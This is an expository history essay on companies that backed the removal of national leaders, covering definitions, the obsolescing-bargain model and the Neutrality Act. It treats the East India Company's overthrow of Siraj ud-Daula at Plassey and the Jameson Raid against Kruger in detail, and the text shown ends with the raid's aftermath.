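# Corporate-backed removals of national leaders, from Plassey to Guatemala and Chile

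## What it means for a company to back the removal of a leader

Companies have several times helped bring down the rulers of countries where they did business. In 1757 the English East India Company, a London trading company with its own army, defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, at the battle of Plassey and replaced him with one of his own commanders. In June 1954 a secret operation by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) forced out President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala. His government had taken land from the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, which had pressed the US government to act against him. In 1970 ITT, an American conglomerate that controlled Chile's telephone company, offered the CIA money to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president. Allende took office anyway, and Chile's armed forces overthrew him in September 1973.

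Winning a battle is very different from offering someone else money, so any comparison of these episodes needs some definitions first. Popular accounts tend to treat them as a single story about corporate power.

A removal is a leader's loss of office against his or her will and outside the country's rules. Coups, invasions and resignations at gunpoint qualify, but election defeats and impeachments that follow the constitution do not. Corporate backing is a company's deliberate help towards a removal, whether through force, money, supplies, information or persuasion. A company backs a coup if it delivers fuel to the mutineers on the night, knowing what they want it for, but not if it only sold fuel to an army that later mutinied. Help counts as backing even if it fails or the removal would have happened without it.

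ITT's offers in 1970 do not quite fit these definitions, because Allende had not yet taken office. They belong with the other cases because ITT kept working against him after his inauguration. Still, ITT's attempt to keep him from taking office is weak evidence about who overthrew him three years later.

### Home, host and the investment that cannot leave

Two governments usually have a stake in the quarrel. The host government is that of the country where the company operates and has property at risk. The home government is that of the country where the company is headquartered or chartered. The United Nations (1983) used similar terms in a draft code of conduct for transnational corporations, defining the home country as the one where the parent entity is located and a host country as any other country where the group has an entity. For ITT in Chile, the home country was the United States.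 A company that moves against the government of its own country faces a harder problem, because that government is both home and host, and the company has no friendly home government to call in.

Companies have mostly feared expropriation by host governments, meaning the taking of private property, with or without compensation. Shotts (2015) distinguishes direct expropriation from "creeping" expropriation, in which new taxes or regulations gradually reduce a company's profits while it keeps its legal title. Expropriation is not unlawful in itself. In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States that affirmed every state's right to expropriate foreign property, on payment of "appropriate compensation" under its own laws. Six developed countries voted against the Charter and ten countries abstained, according to Sauvant (2014), *The Negotiations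 of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*. Judging from the 1983 draft of that code, the main dispute seems to have been over compensation. The draft's four alternative paragraphs on expropriation all accepted the right to take property, but one left compensation to the laws and courts of the expropriating state, while another required prompt payment of full market value in convertible currency.

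The best-known explanation for why land, mines and telephone networks attract this trouble is the obsolescing bargain, a model that Raymond Vernon set out in 1971 and that *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) restates. Before it invests, a company can threaten to go elsewhere, so the host government has to offer good terms. Once the company has built something it cannot take away, it loses that threat and the government gains leverage. If the project then turns out more profitable than expected, and the profits flow abroad, the original terms start to look like a bad deal for the country. Meanwhile, local people learn how to run the business. The government asks for more, perhaps starting with higher taxes and ending with expropriation.

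Suppose a mine costs 100 to build, will earn 150 over its life after running costs, and has equipment the company could sell for 10 if it closed the mine. Before construction, the government can take at most 50 of the earnings, because the company would not build if it kept less than 100. After construction, the company is better off staying as long as it keeps more than 10, so the government can take almost 140. The extra 90 is the company's sunk cost, the part of its investment it cannot recover by leaving. This calculation ignores the effect on future investors. A telephone network is among the most sunk investments, because a company cannot take the trenches with it when it leaves.

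The model fits the record best in mining and petroleum, where it was first applied. Hajzler (2011) reports in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* that these industries have suffered expropriation more often than their share of investment and output would suggest. Sauvant puts the peak of nationalisations in the early 1970s. The model fits other industries less well. Eden and colleagues describe a widespread view among scholars of international business that it is no longer useful, because companies kept their bargaining power in case after case. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign manufacturers were seeking entry to the market, and the companies gained ground later as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

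A sunk investment supplies only a motive, and companies that fear for their property have other ways to protect it. Kennecott, an American copper company in Chile, had built alliances inside and outside the country before the government nationalised its mines in 1971. It recovered nearly full compensation, according to a study by Theodore Moran that Eden and colleagues summarise. Anaconda, another American copper company there, had no domestic allies and got nothing. Kennecott protected itself by making its mines expensive to take, which does not require a coup.

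### Four forms of backing

Companies that go beyond bargaining have done so in four ways, which differ mainly in who does the fighting and who pays for it.

A company can use its own army to remove a leader. The East India Company could do this because its royal charters let it raise troops and make war in Asia, but companies of this kind have more or less disappeared. The company's own officers give the orders, so its responsibility is comparatively easy to establish, even where local allies share in the plot.

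A company can also pay for a private expedition, an armed force that the company or its owner funds or equips and sends against a government. American law has treated this as a distinct offence since 1794, when Congress passed the first Neutrality Act. The crime covers anyone who, within the United States, knowingly starts, prepares, joins or "furnishes the money for" a military expedition against a country with which the United States is at peace. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 960* (2024) shows that this wording was still in force in January 2024. In an 1898 case about ships bound for Cuba, quoted at length in the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Neutrality Act* (1984), the judge told the jury that a body of men "whether few or many" was enough, provided they had banded together in the United States to fight abroad and set out with arms or expected to pick them up on the way. Someone who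 only provided transport was also guilty if he knew what the voyage was for.

The company can also persuade or help its home government to act. Sometimes the government intervenes openly, but in the twentieth-century cases it more often used covert action, an operation abroad designed to hide the government's part in it. The company may contribute only arguments, or it may also provide intelligence, transport or cash. Acting through the government has a legal advantage as well as a military one. The Department of Justice takes the view that the Neutrality Act binds private persons but not officials acting in the course of their duties. On that view, an expedition that would be a crime if a company sent it is not a crime under the Act if the CIA sends it. A federal court in California doubted this in 1983, in a case about Nicaraguan exiles, but an appeals court later reversed the decision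 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

This form is also the hardest to identify, because a company and a government can be so close that nobody can tell which persuaded the other. In Iran in 1953, for example, the CIA and Britain's MI6 engineered the fall of Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh after he had nationalised the oilfields of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The economists Dube, Kaplan and Naidu recount that Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who ran the operation on the ground, alleged that the company had proposed the first plan for the coup, though this is one participant's account. Since the British government owned most of the company, it is also unclear what "persuading the home government" would mean. The draft UN code also covered the reverse case, with a paragraph warning states against using corporations as instruments to intervene in other countries.

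Finally, a company can finance the leader's domestic opponents, such as army officers, rebels, or a party or newspaper that is working for a coup. Whether this counts as backing a removal depends more on the purpose of the money than on who receives it. Funding a candidate's election campaign against the leader may be illegal, and is often scandalous, but it does not count, because an election defeat is not a removal. Giving the same politician money for an uprising would count.

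Real cases mix these forms. ITT offered money to the CIA for use against Allende inside Chile, which combined help to the company's home government with finance for Allende's domestic opponents. It seems best to classify such an offer by whom the company approached, in this case the CIA.

### Lobbying, trade and profit

Companies mostly want better terms from governments, and they ask for them openly. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly rich countries, accepts such lobbying in its voluntary guidelines for multinational enterprises, but calls for "transparency and integrity" and asks companies to abstain from "any improper involvement in political activities". The guidelines do not define "improper" in that passage, so they are not much help in hard cases.

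The draft UN code came closer to a usable distinction. It allowed a home government to take up the cause of one of its companies abroad once the company had exhausted the remedies available in the host country. It ruled out coercion that would breach the UN Charter, as well as company requests for such coercion. Negotiators had agreed on these provisions except for whether to use "shall" or "should". They were still divided on the broader rule against interfering in a country's internal affairs, where the word "illegally" remained in brackets, presumably because some delegations wanted to allow legal interference. The talks eventually failed, so none of this became a rule, but the distinction is sensible. It treats a company's request for a diplomatic protest as lobbying and a request for a coup as backing the removal of a leader.

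Heavy pressure on a government can still be lobbying rather than support for removing its leader. When Canada adopted its National Energy Program, foreign oil companies enlisted the US government, moved rigs out of the country and cancelled new investment. According to the account Eden and colleagues cite, they defeated the policy. They wanted a different energy policy and did not need a different prime minister to get it. Cases are borderline when a company presses its home government to be "firm" with a host government without saying how. In those cases, only the documents can show what the company knew and wanted.

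Ordinary trade raises a similar problem, and an American legal opinion from 1895 offers a test. With Cuba in revolt against Spain, Attorney General Judson Harmon advised that Americans could sell and ship arms to people in Cuba, no matter how strongly anyone suspected that rebels would use them. But if the sellers were part of a plan to use force against the Spanish authorities, the enterprise was "not commercial, but military". Although Harmon was interpreting a statute about expeditions, his test also works well enough for companies that supply fuel, aircraft or telephone lines.

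A company's profit from a coup is weak evidence that the company backed it. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) measured how the share prices of nationalised companies moved when the US government secretly authorised coups against the governments that had nationalised them. Over four days, a fully nationalised company gained an average of 9% beyond what the market would predict, and over sixteen days more than 13%. The top-secret authorisations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups themselves did, so somebody was evidently trading on leaked information. This shows that investors expected the companies to gain, but not that the companies helped bring about the coups. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu say they cannot identify the traders or the source of the leak.

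Personal connections are only slightly better evidence. The Belgian minister for African affairs, who helped plan action against Patrice Lumumba's government in the Congo in 1960, was the nephew of an administrator of Union Minière, the mining company with the most to lose there. Such a tie makes persuasion easier and therefore more likely, but it is not an act by the company.

### How a leader can lose office

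*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a standard dataset that political scientists use to classify how leaders lose office. Three of its categories matter for these cases. In a regular exit, the leader leaves according to the country's rules and customs, for instance by losing an election or reaching a term limit. An irregular exit breaks those rules, usually because domestic opponents use or threaten force, as in a coup or a revolt. In a foreign removal, another state removes the leader directly, for instance through a successful invasion. Irregular exits and foreign removals can both be removals in the sense defined above, but regular exits cannot.

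These categories classify a removal by who carried it out, not by who wanted it or paid for it. Goemans and colleagues count Allende's fall as an irregular exit rather than a foreign removal because Chilean soldiers carried out the coup, even if the United States orchestrated it. A company that worked through the CIA, which worked through Chilean officers, would be two steps removed from the people the category describes.

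Each case raises three questions: what the company did, as shown by documents and testimony rather than inferred from its interests; whether the leader might have survived had the company stayed out; and who is recorded as responsible. Writers often conflate these questions. Sauvant, for example, writes that ITT's interference in Chile "eventually contributed to the overthrow" of Allende. ITT's interference is well documented, but the claim that it contributed to a coup three years later is separate and needs evidence about the generals as well as about ITT.

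## Bengal, 1757 to 1765: a company with its own army

The men who overthrew Siraj ud-Daula had to explain themselves to their employers in London, so they left many written records. Muir (1915), in *The Making of British India*, printed many of their letters and the treaties they signed. Nearly all of these records come from the winning side. In the most important letter, the writers tried to justify their decision to break a peace that was less than three months old.

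### A trading company that could make war

The East India Company began in 1600, when the Crown granted London merchants a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Its shareholders met every quarter, and its directors met three times a week to run the business. In Asia it traded from "factories", trading posts with warehouses, where its employees bought textiles and other goods to ship to England. Their salaries were tiny, and many also traded locally for their own profit.

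The Company's first charter gave it no explicit power to wage war. *The Rise of the Company-State* describes this as a clear disadvantage against its Dutch rival, which had that power from 1602. In 1661 the Crown allowed the Company to raise its own forces, choose their commanders, send out warships and make peace with non-Christian rulers, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), which draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders. Philip Stern, in *The Company-State*, treats the Company as a form of government well before 1757, since it already collected taxes, managed public health and fought wars.

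The East India Company was militarily weak in Bengal before Plassey. In June 1756 the garrison of Calcutta, its main settlement there, had 190 regular soldiers, of whom only 60 were European. The Company built its large army later, partly with revenue from Bengal. In 1769 Robert Clive, who had commanded the Company's troops at Plassey, told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 men.

The Company had a lot to lose in Bengal. The region supplied about 70% of its trade by the late 1720s, and the Company could not recover the money it had spent on its fort and warehouses there.

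### The loss and recovery of Calcutta

The nawab of Bengal nominally governed for the Mughal emperor in Delhi but was in practice an independent ruler. Siraj ud-Daula succeeded his grandfather, Alivardi Khan, in April 1756 and fell out with the English almost at once.

The Company and the nawab disagreed about forts and taxes. In 1717 the emperor had allowed the Company to move goods it bought for export through Bengal duty-free, using a pass called a dastak. Company employees also used these passes for their private trade inside Bengal, which the grant did not cover. The French council at Chandernagore, a few miles upriver, thought the English had provoked the nawab by their "arrogance" and by sheltering one of his enemies, though the French were commercial rivals and about to go to war with England.

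John Zephaniah Holwell, a magistrate and member of the Calcutta council, had heard letters read aloud in which the nawab swore to drive the English from the country unless they traded on the terms in force before the imperial grant. Holwell also reported at second hand what Alivardi told his grandson before he died: "Suffer them not, my son, to have fortifications or soldiers." Alivardi supposedly pointed to southern India, where Europeans had used quarrels between local kings to seize their lands. Whether or not Alivardi said this, the Company later did much the same in Bengal.

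On 4 June 1756 the English surrendered their factory at Kasimbazar, near the nawab's capital of Murshidabad. The nawab then marched on Calcutta. The governor, Roger Drake, escaped to a ship on 19 June, leaving the garrison behind. The fort fell the next day. The nawab's men shut their prisoners in a small room overnight, and most of them suffocated. Holwell, a survivor, said that about 16 of some 165 or 170 came out alive. He blamed the nawab personally, but Muir considers this unjust because the nawab was miles away when the order was given.

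Letters from the time suggest that the French did not join the attack on Calcutta, although *Corporate Sovereign Awakening* says they did. The French council described the siege as an outsider would, and Holwell complained that the French had refused to send help, then thanked them for their kindness to the survivors.

The Company's council at Madras sent Clive with soldiers and Admiral Charles Watson with a Royal Navy squadron. They retook Calcutta in January 1757, and on 4 February Clive defeated the nawab's army. Five days later the nawab signed a treaty that confirmed the Company's trading privileges, promised restitution for its losses and let it fortify Calcutta as it saw fit.

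On paper, the Company had won its quarrel with Siraj ud-Daula while he was still nawab. It did not need to remove him to get its property back, unless it believed he would break his word. In March Clive and Watson captured French Chandernagore, since Britain and France were now at war. The nawab protected French fugitives and reportedly wrote to the Marquis de Bussy, who commanded a French force in Hyderabad, inviting him to Bengal.

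### The secret treaty and its price

On 1 May Clive showed two letters to the Select Committee, the senior employees who ran the Company's secret business in Calcutta. The letters came from William Watts, the Company's agent at Kasimbazar. Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the nawab's army, had sent Watts a message through an Armenian merchant. He claimed that most of the nawab's chief officers were ready to set up another ruler if the English would support them with troops, and he asked what land and money the English would want.

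The committee explained its answer in a dispatch to London on 14 July, three weeks after the battle. Its members did not expect the nawab to keep the February treaty. He was slow to carry it out, and they were convinced that he was only waiting for the French. They also thought so many people hated him that someone would probably attempt a revolution anyway, perhaps successfully. If the Company stayed out, it would gain little, whereas by joining they could "make our own terms". This last reason seems the most candid, because it would have applied even if the nawab had meant to keep the peace.

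Mir Jafar's agent returned with terms that the committee thought better than those it had requested. Watson and the committee signed on 19 May, and Mir Jafar signed on 5 June and swore to keep the agreement. The sums appear in the treaty text that The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, published in February 1758. A lakh is 100,000 rupees.

| Recipient | Lakh of rupees | Sterling at £10,000 a lakh |
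|---|---|---|
| The Company | 100 | £1,000,000 |
| English inhabitants of Calcutta | 50 | £500,000 |
| Hindu, Muslim and other inhabitants | 20 | £200,000 |
| Armenian inhabitants | 7 | £70,000 |
| Total under the treaty | 177 | £1,770,000 |
| Squadron and troops, outside the treaty | 50 | £500,000 |

The sterling figures use Muir's exchange rate. The Gazette put a lakh at about £12,500, which would make the treaty total about £2.2 million.

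Mir Jafar described these payments as compensation for the loss of Calcutta. He also promised never again to let the French settle in Bengal, Bihar or Orissa, to build no new forts on the river below Hugli, and to pay for English troops whenever he called on them. The Company would collect the land revenue south of Calcutta in return for a fixed annual payment. Clive guessed that this land would yield 10 lakh a year.

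A merchant named Omichand, who had acted as a go-between, demanded a high price for keeping the secret. In response, the English prepared two treaties, one with an article promising him 20 lakh and another, which they meant to honour, without it. A British Library catalogue entry describes a copy with twelve articles that omits the promise to Omichand. The committee did not mention him in its dispatch to London.

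The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, had joined the plot because Siraj ud-Daula had mistreated them. They seem to have mattered as much after the battle as before, since Clive relied on them to settle the payments and get the emperor's court to recognise the new nawab.

### Plassey, 23 June 1757

Clive set out on 13 June with about 1,000 European soldiers, 2,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers in European service) and eight cannon. Mir Jafar had given him only promises. The historian Sushil Chaudhury traces the next ten days through the Company's records in *The Road to Plassey*, an excerpt from a 1998 paper published in The Daily Star. The nawab had dismissed Mir Jafar around 9 June, but the two had then reconciled and sworn loyalty to each other on the Koran. Clive halted at the town of Katwa to wait for news. On 19 June he wrote that he would not cross the river unless Mir Jafar joined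 him. He was still undecided on 21 June, but he crossed the next evening.

At dawn on 23 June the nawab's army came out to meet Clive. He estimated it at 15,000 cavalry and 35,000 infantry, with more than 40 cannon, which meant he was outnumbered roughly seventeen to one. He kept his men behind the mud banks of a large grove and planned to attack the enemy camp after dark. Around noon the nawab's army withdrew its guns. The English advanced to higher ground near the camp and used their field guns to drive the enemy back each time it tried to bring its cannon out again. The nawab's troops began to waver after four or five of their senior officers had died, and Clive stormed the camp. He counted 22 of his own men dead and 50 wounded, and put the enemy dead at about 500.

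A large part of the nawab's army did not fight. It hovered to Clive's right throughout the battle, and Clive's men fired at it whenever it came close because it made no signal. Its commanders sent Clive their congratulations after the battle, and Mir Jafar came to see him the next day.

Siraj ud-Daula fled to Murshidabad and then left the city with two or three attendants. Mir Jafar's men caught him near Rajmahal and brought him back, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed, supposedly without his father's knowledge. At the palace Mir Jafar refused to sit on the throne until Clive placed him there.

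The treasury held only about 150 lakh, less than Mir Jafar owed under the treaty alone. The head of the Jagat Seth house decided that Mir Jafar should pay half at once, two-thirds of it in coin and the rest in plate, jewels and goods, and the other half over three years. The Company's leading employees also received private gifts. A parliamentary committee later put these at about £1.25 million, including £234,000 for Clive, and counted only gifts that had been proved or admitted. By that count, the leading employees made about as much from the revolution as the Company itself. In 1759 Mir Jafar also gave Clive the right to the annual rent that the Company owed for its new lands.

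### Mir Qasim and the return of Mir Jafar

A week after the battle, Clive assured Mir Jafar that the English would stay out of his government and attend to trade. The Company could not keep to this, mainly because its employees had found out how much money they could make. The nawab's officials no longer dared to stop a boat flying an English flag, so the employees carried goods around Bengal free of duty, and Indian traders paid them to use their passes. The nawab lost revenue he needed to pay his debts to the Company. He also depended on its troops to fight invaders, and he had to pay for them.

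The Company's men in Calcutta blamed Mir Jafar. In 1760 the new governor, Henry Vansittart, persuaded him to let his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, run the government, and Mir Qasim soon replaced him as nawab. Mir Qasim gave the Company the revenues of three districts, Burdwan, Midnapur and Chittagong, to pay for its army. It is debatable whether this was a removal or a retirement, since there was no battle, but Mir Jafar had no protection except the Company's troops and was hardly free to refuse.

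Mir Qasim was a more capable ruler. He paid his army the wages it was owed, cut court spending and asked the Company to make its employees pay the same duties as other merchants. Vansittart and Warren Hastings, then a junior colleague, took his side. Hastings reported in 1762 that almost every boat he passed on the river flew an English flag. The two men worked out a compromise with the nawab, but the council rejected it. Most council members profited from the private trade, and under the Company's rules the council could overrule the governor.

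Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everyone. This ended the English advantage without raising their duties, and in March 1763 the council demanded that he restore the duties for all other merchants. Only Vansittart and Hastings objected.

The fighting began when William Ellis, the Company's chief at Patna, attacked the city. Vansittart wrote that the English were indisputably the first aggressors, and he believed Ellis had wanted a war from the start. After a run of defeats, Mir Qasim killed English prisoners, which ended any chance of a settlement. The Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne in 1763 and drove Mir Qasim out of Bengal. Mir Qasim allied with the nawab of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, but the Company's army defeated them at Buxar in 1764.

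Mir Jafar died soon afterwards and a boy succeeded him. On 12 August 1765 the emperor, who now depended on the English, granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return it promised him 26 lakh rupees a year, or about £260,000. Clive, back in Bengal as governor, put the net revenue of the three provinces at about £3 million. The nawab kept his title and received a fixed allowance.

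### Who led the conspiracy?

Although the Company's troops won the battle, some historians think that Bengali insiders began the plot and used the Company to carry it out. The committee's dispatch supports this view, because in its version Mir Jafar made the offer and the English accepted. The Daily Star's *Plassey* dates the conspiracy at Murshidabad to before Clive arrived in Bengal. An interview in The Daily Star also makes the military argument that Clive could not have put his own man on the throne if the nawab's whole army had fought.

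Chaudhury rejects this reading. He argues that the British engineered the plot, drew in a group of influential courtiers and then had to keep persuading them until the last moment. Watts expected the conspirators only to "stand neutral, and wait the event of a battle". In case Mir Jafar backed out, Clive considered holding his position through the rainy season and then allying with the Marathas, the raja of Birbhum or the emperor's chief minister. Chaudhury reasons that if Clive was willing to go ahead without Mir Jafar, the British wanted the revolution for themselves. Dawn's *A new look at the Plassey conspiracy* (2018), a review of one of Chaudhury's books, contrasts him with P. J. Marshall and Rajat Kanta Ray, who give the plotters at court a larger role. Banglapedia's *Palashi, The Battle of* sides with Chaudhury, but its wording is so close to his that it is hardly an independent source.

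The two sides disagree less than it seems. Chaudhury's evidence is strongest for June 1757, when the English were plainly pushing the plot forward. It is weaker on who first approached whom in April, because the main witnesses are Company men, who had a strong motive to tell London that a Bengali had asked for their help. Banglapedia also accepts that some courtiers were already plotting, but argues that they would probably have achieved nothing without the British.

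Clive's other plans also support the case for court leadership. All of them involved an alliance with another Indian power, so he evidently doubted that he could succeed alone. The Company needed an Indian partner in 1757, although it did not have to be Mir Jafar. By 1760 the Company did not need Mir Qasim to bring a faction of the army, because it already controlled the only troops that mattered. The case for court leadership is therefore reasonable for the start of the first plot but weak for everything after it.

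### The part played by the British state

The Royal Navy and royal soldiers took part in the Company's campaign in Bengal, although short accounts such as the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* describe the victors as Company troops. Navy ships played a large part in the campaign before Plassey, and the British Library catalogue lists the logs of two of them, the Kent and the Tyger, for the taking of Calcutta and Chandernagore. After the battle, Clive sent Captain Eyre Coote, of Colonel Adlercron's regiment in the royal army, to chase the remaining French. Admiral Watson was a party to the treaty with Mir Jafar, who gave 50 lakh to the squadron and the troops.

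The Company's Select Committee decided to replace the nawab. Its members debated this as a business decision, weighing the Company's gains and risks, and did not cite any order from the government in London. Crown forces had come to recover the Company's settlements and fight the French, and the Company probably could not have retaken Calcutta so easily without them. When the Crown's lawyers advised on how to divide the spoils in 1757, they implied that two separate wars were going on at once, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening*.

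Later events also make a government plan seem unlikely. In January 1759 Clive wrote privately to William Pitt, the minister running the war, to suggest that the state take over Bengal. He thought that a small force from Britain would be enough and that the country would bring in £2 million a year. Pitt gave Clive's agent an evasive answer, and he would presumably have shown more interest if the government had set out to conquer Bengal.

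The British state provided much of the force, and the Company's employees decided how to use it. Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, can't settle how to label the result because it begins in 1875.

### Calcutta acts, London finds out

The directors in London had no say in the decision. A letter took about five months to reach them, and the battle came only 53 days after the committee's meeting on 1 May. The committee could have kept the peace and asked for instructions. Instead it acted first and explained later, then asked the directors for 2,000 European soldiers to protect what it had won. The slow post gave employees an excuse for acting without instructions that no company has today, including AI companies.

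Muir maintains that neither the Company nor most of its chief representatives in India ever planned or wanted an empire. He admired British rule in India, and his view is lenient toward the directors. They had written to Bombay in 1689 that revenue "must make us a nation in India", and in 1691 they held up the Dutch company as a model because it paid for its power out of local taxes. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening* uses such letters, along with the later minutes, to argue that the directors came to regard the Company as a sovereign. This evidence suggests that the men in Calcutta had grounds to expect forgiveness if they succeeded, though it does not show that the directors ordered them to depose Siraj ud-Daula. The directors did forgive them. They were delighted with the new trading position, and Clive later testified that they had approved of the gifts he had accepted.

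The directors' attitude changed once their employees' profits began to hurt the Company. When they sent Clive back to Bengal, they gave him instructions condemning the private trade and the treaty their employees had extracted by force to protect it. They complained that the employees had used the Company's army to make themselves rich, without any benefit to the Company.

The war of 1763 was a different kind of event from Plassey. In 1757 the Company and its employees wanted the same thing, and the body that ran its affairs in Bengal made the decision, so it is reasonable to say that the Company removed Siraj ud-Daula. In 1763 a majority of the council fought Mir Qasim over duties on goods owned by council members and their friends. They had the legal authority to use the Company's army, but they used it mostly for their own purposes.

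### Parliament takes control

Parliament first reacted to the conquest by asking for money. After an inquiry in 1767, the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, which Muir calls "a share of the plunder". Wars and corruption drained the Company's funds. In 1770 a famine killed perhaps a third of Bengal's population, and the Company's harsh collection of the land revenue probably made the famine worse. By then the Company could no longer pay the £400,000, and it eventually asked the government for a rescue worth £1.5 million.

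This gave Parliament leverage over the Company, and members began to investigate how it had acquired Bengal. Clive had to defend himself, and he told a committee in 1772 that the Company's rules had allowed presents in 1757. He said an honourable present was a reward for services from a prince who was independent and free to refuse. Mir Jafar did not clearly meet that standard, because he had waited for Clive to put him on the throne.

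Parliament voted by a wide margin for John Burgoyne's motion that all territory acquired by British subjects belonged to the Crown, but it cleared Clive of every charge.

The Regulating Act of 1773 was more cautious than Burgoyne's motion. Lord North, the prime minister, left open who owned Bengal. He also let the Company keep its monopoly, because Britain received its income from India through the Company's trade. In exchange for the rescue, Parliament created the post of governor-general in India, and Hastings was the first to hold it. The directors fought hardest over appointments, saying they would rather go without the money than lose the right to choose their own officers. Letters to and from India took ten months, so whoever chose the officers largely decided whether there would be a war.

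William Pitt the Younger's India Act of 1784 went further. It set up six commissioners to supervise the Company's affairs in India on behalf of the government, and it forbade the Company to "pursue schemes of conquest and extension of dominion". Twenty-seven years after Plassey, the Company no longer had the right to overthrow a ruler on its own authority, as it had overthrown Siraj ud-Daula. The conquests continued despite the ban. In 1799 the Company's army overthrew Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, though by then ministers in London shared the responsibility.

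## Transvaal and Honduras: companies behind private expeditions

Fifteen years after Parliament dissolved the East India Company in 1874, the British government chartered a new company on the same model, the British South Africa Company. Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate, founded it to take and govern land north of the Transvaal, in what became Rhodesia. Its royal charter let it keep a police force there, which saved the British Treasury the cost of running another colony.

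On 29 December 1895, just under 500 men, mostly company police, rode into the Transvaal to help overthrow President Paul Kruger. The Transvaal was an independent republic governed by the Boers, descendants of mainly Dutch settlers. The men surrendered on 2 January. Fifteen years later, Samuel Zemurray, an American banana grower, backed an expedition against President Miguel Dávila of Honduras. The expedition sailed with one second-hand ship, and Dávila was out of office about three months later.

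The Transvaal and Honduras expeditions were both private, though the Transvaal one, known as the Jameson Raid after its leader, came close to a company using its own army. Unlike the East India Company, Rhodes's company had no right to make war, so its police had no more authority in the Transvaal than any other armed foreigners.

### The plan for Johannesburg

Rhodes was prime minister of the Cape Colony, a British possession south of the Transvaal. He also controlled De Beers, the diamond company, and Gold Fields of South Africa, which had mines in the Transvaal. After gold was discovered near Johannesburg in 1886, foreigners, most of them British, poured into the republic. Kruger's government taxed them but kept most of them from voting, since they might have outvoted the Boers. In the autumn of 1895 Kruger also closed the river fords to goods from the Cape, and he reopened them only under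 British pressure. Rhodes wanted a South African federation under the British flag, and Kruger stood in the way. Rhodes had a large stake in both business and politics, so it is hard to say how much each motivated him.

In Johannesburg a group of wealthy foreigners formed a Reform Committee, which demanded a stable constitution, a fair franchise law, independent judges and better schools. Rhodes's brother Frank was one of its leaders. Johannesburg was to rise against Kruger, and Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor who ran Rhodesia for the company, was to ride in with the police in support.

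Jameson needed an excuse to invade, so the plotters obtained a letter inviting him to come. According to a Cape parliamentary committee's findings, which The Spectator printed in July 1896, they had the letter four weeks before its supposed date and set the date of the invasion weeks ahead. They called the rising the "flotation", the term for offering a company's shares to the public.

### A raid without a rising

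The planned uprising in Johannesburg did not happen. The reformers postponed it, partly because they could not agree on whether they were fighting for a better republic or for British rule. They sent Jameson messages asking him to wait, but he set out anyway from Pitsani, in the British protectorate of Bechuanaland.

Percy FitzPatrick, a member of the Reform Committee, later wrote in *The Invasion* that Jameson's men heard the letter of invitation read aloud and asked whether they were fighting under the Queen's orders. Their officers avoided the question, replying that they were going to fight for the supremacy of the British flag. A considerable number refused to go. People said at first that 700 men had set out, but only about 480 seem to have left the protectorate.

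The Reform Committee armed some men once it heard that Jameson was coming. In a friendly letter to him, it admitted, "We are not in possession of the town." It also promised to send some men to meet him, and the two sides later quarrelled over whether it had offered 300. FitzPatrick and other witnesses swore that the letter gave no number and meant only a small escort to show Jameson to his camp. Parts of the letter were missing by then, and the witnesses had an obvious interest in denying that they had abandoned him. But 300 men would hardly have saved the plan, which depended on Kruger losing control of his richest town. As it was, the Boers could send everyone they had against Jameson. They surrounded his column short of Johannesburg, killing 18 of his men and wounding 40, while 4 Boers were killed and 5 wounded.

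### What Chamberlain knew

Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary and the British minister responsible for the company, repudiated the raid while it was still under way. Many people suspected he had known about it beforehand. In January 1897, a motion in the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard, the official report of its debates, proposed a select committee on the raid and the company's administration.

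The committee reported that July. According to *The Raid on the Transvaal*, a press telegram in Papers Past, it found that Rhodes had no justification for subsidising and organising an armed insurrection or for using the company's forces in it, but that Jameson had gone in without Rhodes's authority. It accepted Chamberlain's word that he had known nothing. The officials it blamed were in Africa. According to another report in Papers Past, it strongly condemned Sir Graham Bower, secretary to the High Commissioner at the Cape, and censured F. J. Newton, the resident commissioner in Bechuanaland, who admitted that he had known of Jameson's intentions and helped him without telling the High Commissioner. Henry Labouchere, a Radical member of the committee, complained in a minority report that it had failed to establish the truth about the Colonial Office's alleged complicity.

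Labouchere had a point, because the committee had not seen all the evidence. Rhodes's lawyer, Hawksley, refused to produce certain telegrams, though he had shown them to Chamberlain in July 1896 at Chamberlain's request. A motion recorded in Hansard for 26 July 1897 regretted the "inconclusive" report and called for Hawksley to appear before the House with the telegrams, but the House voted it down. Bower later set out a case against the Colonial Office in his reminiscences, though he had his own reputation to restore.

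The committee also cleared the Colonial Office only of having had warning of an "incursion", which is different from a rising. In late 1895 Chamberlain's department had let the company take over the strip of borderland where Jameson's men camped, officially to protect a railway. Chamberlain may well have known that Johannesburg was expected to rise and that the police were there to help, without knowing that Jameson would go in alone. This seems the most likely reading, because Jameson went without even Rhodes's permission, but the evidence does not prove it.

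### Light penalties

Kruger handed Jameson over to the British, and a London court sentenced him to fifteen months in prison. He was released early because of ill health and later served as prime minister of the Cape from 1904 to 1908. A Transvaal court sentenced four of the Reform Committee's leaders to death, but Kruger commuted the sentences to fines of £25,000 each. Rhodes resigned as prime minister and gave up his seat on the company's board for a time, but no court tried him.

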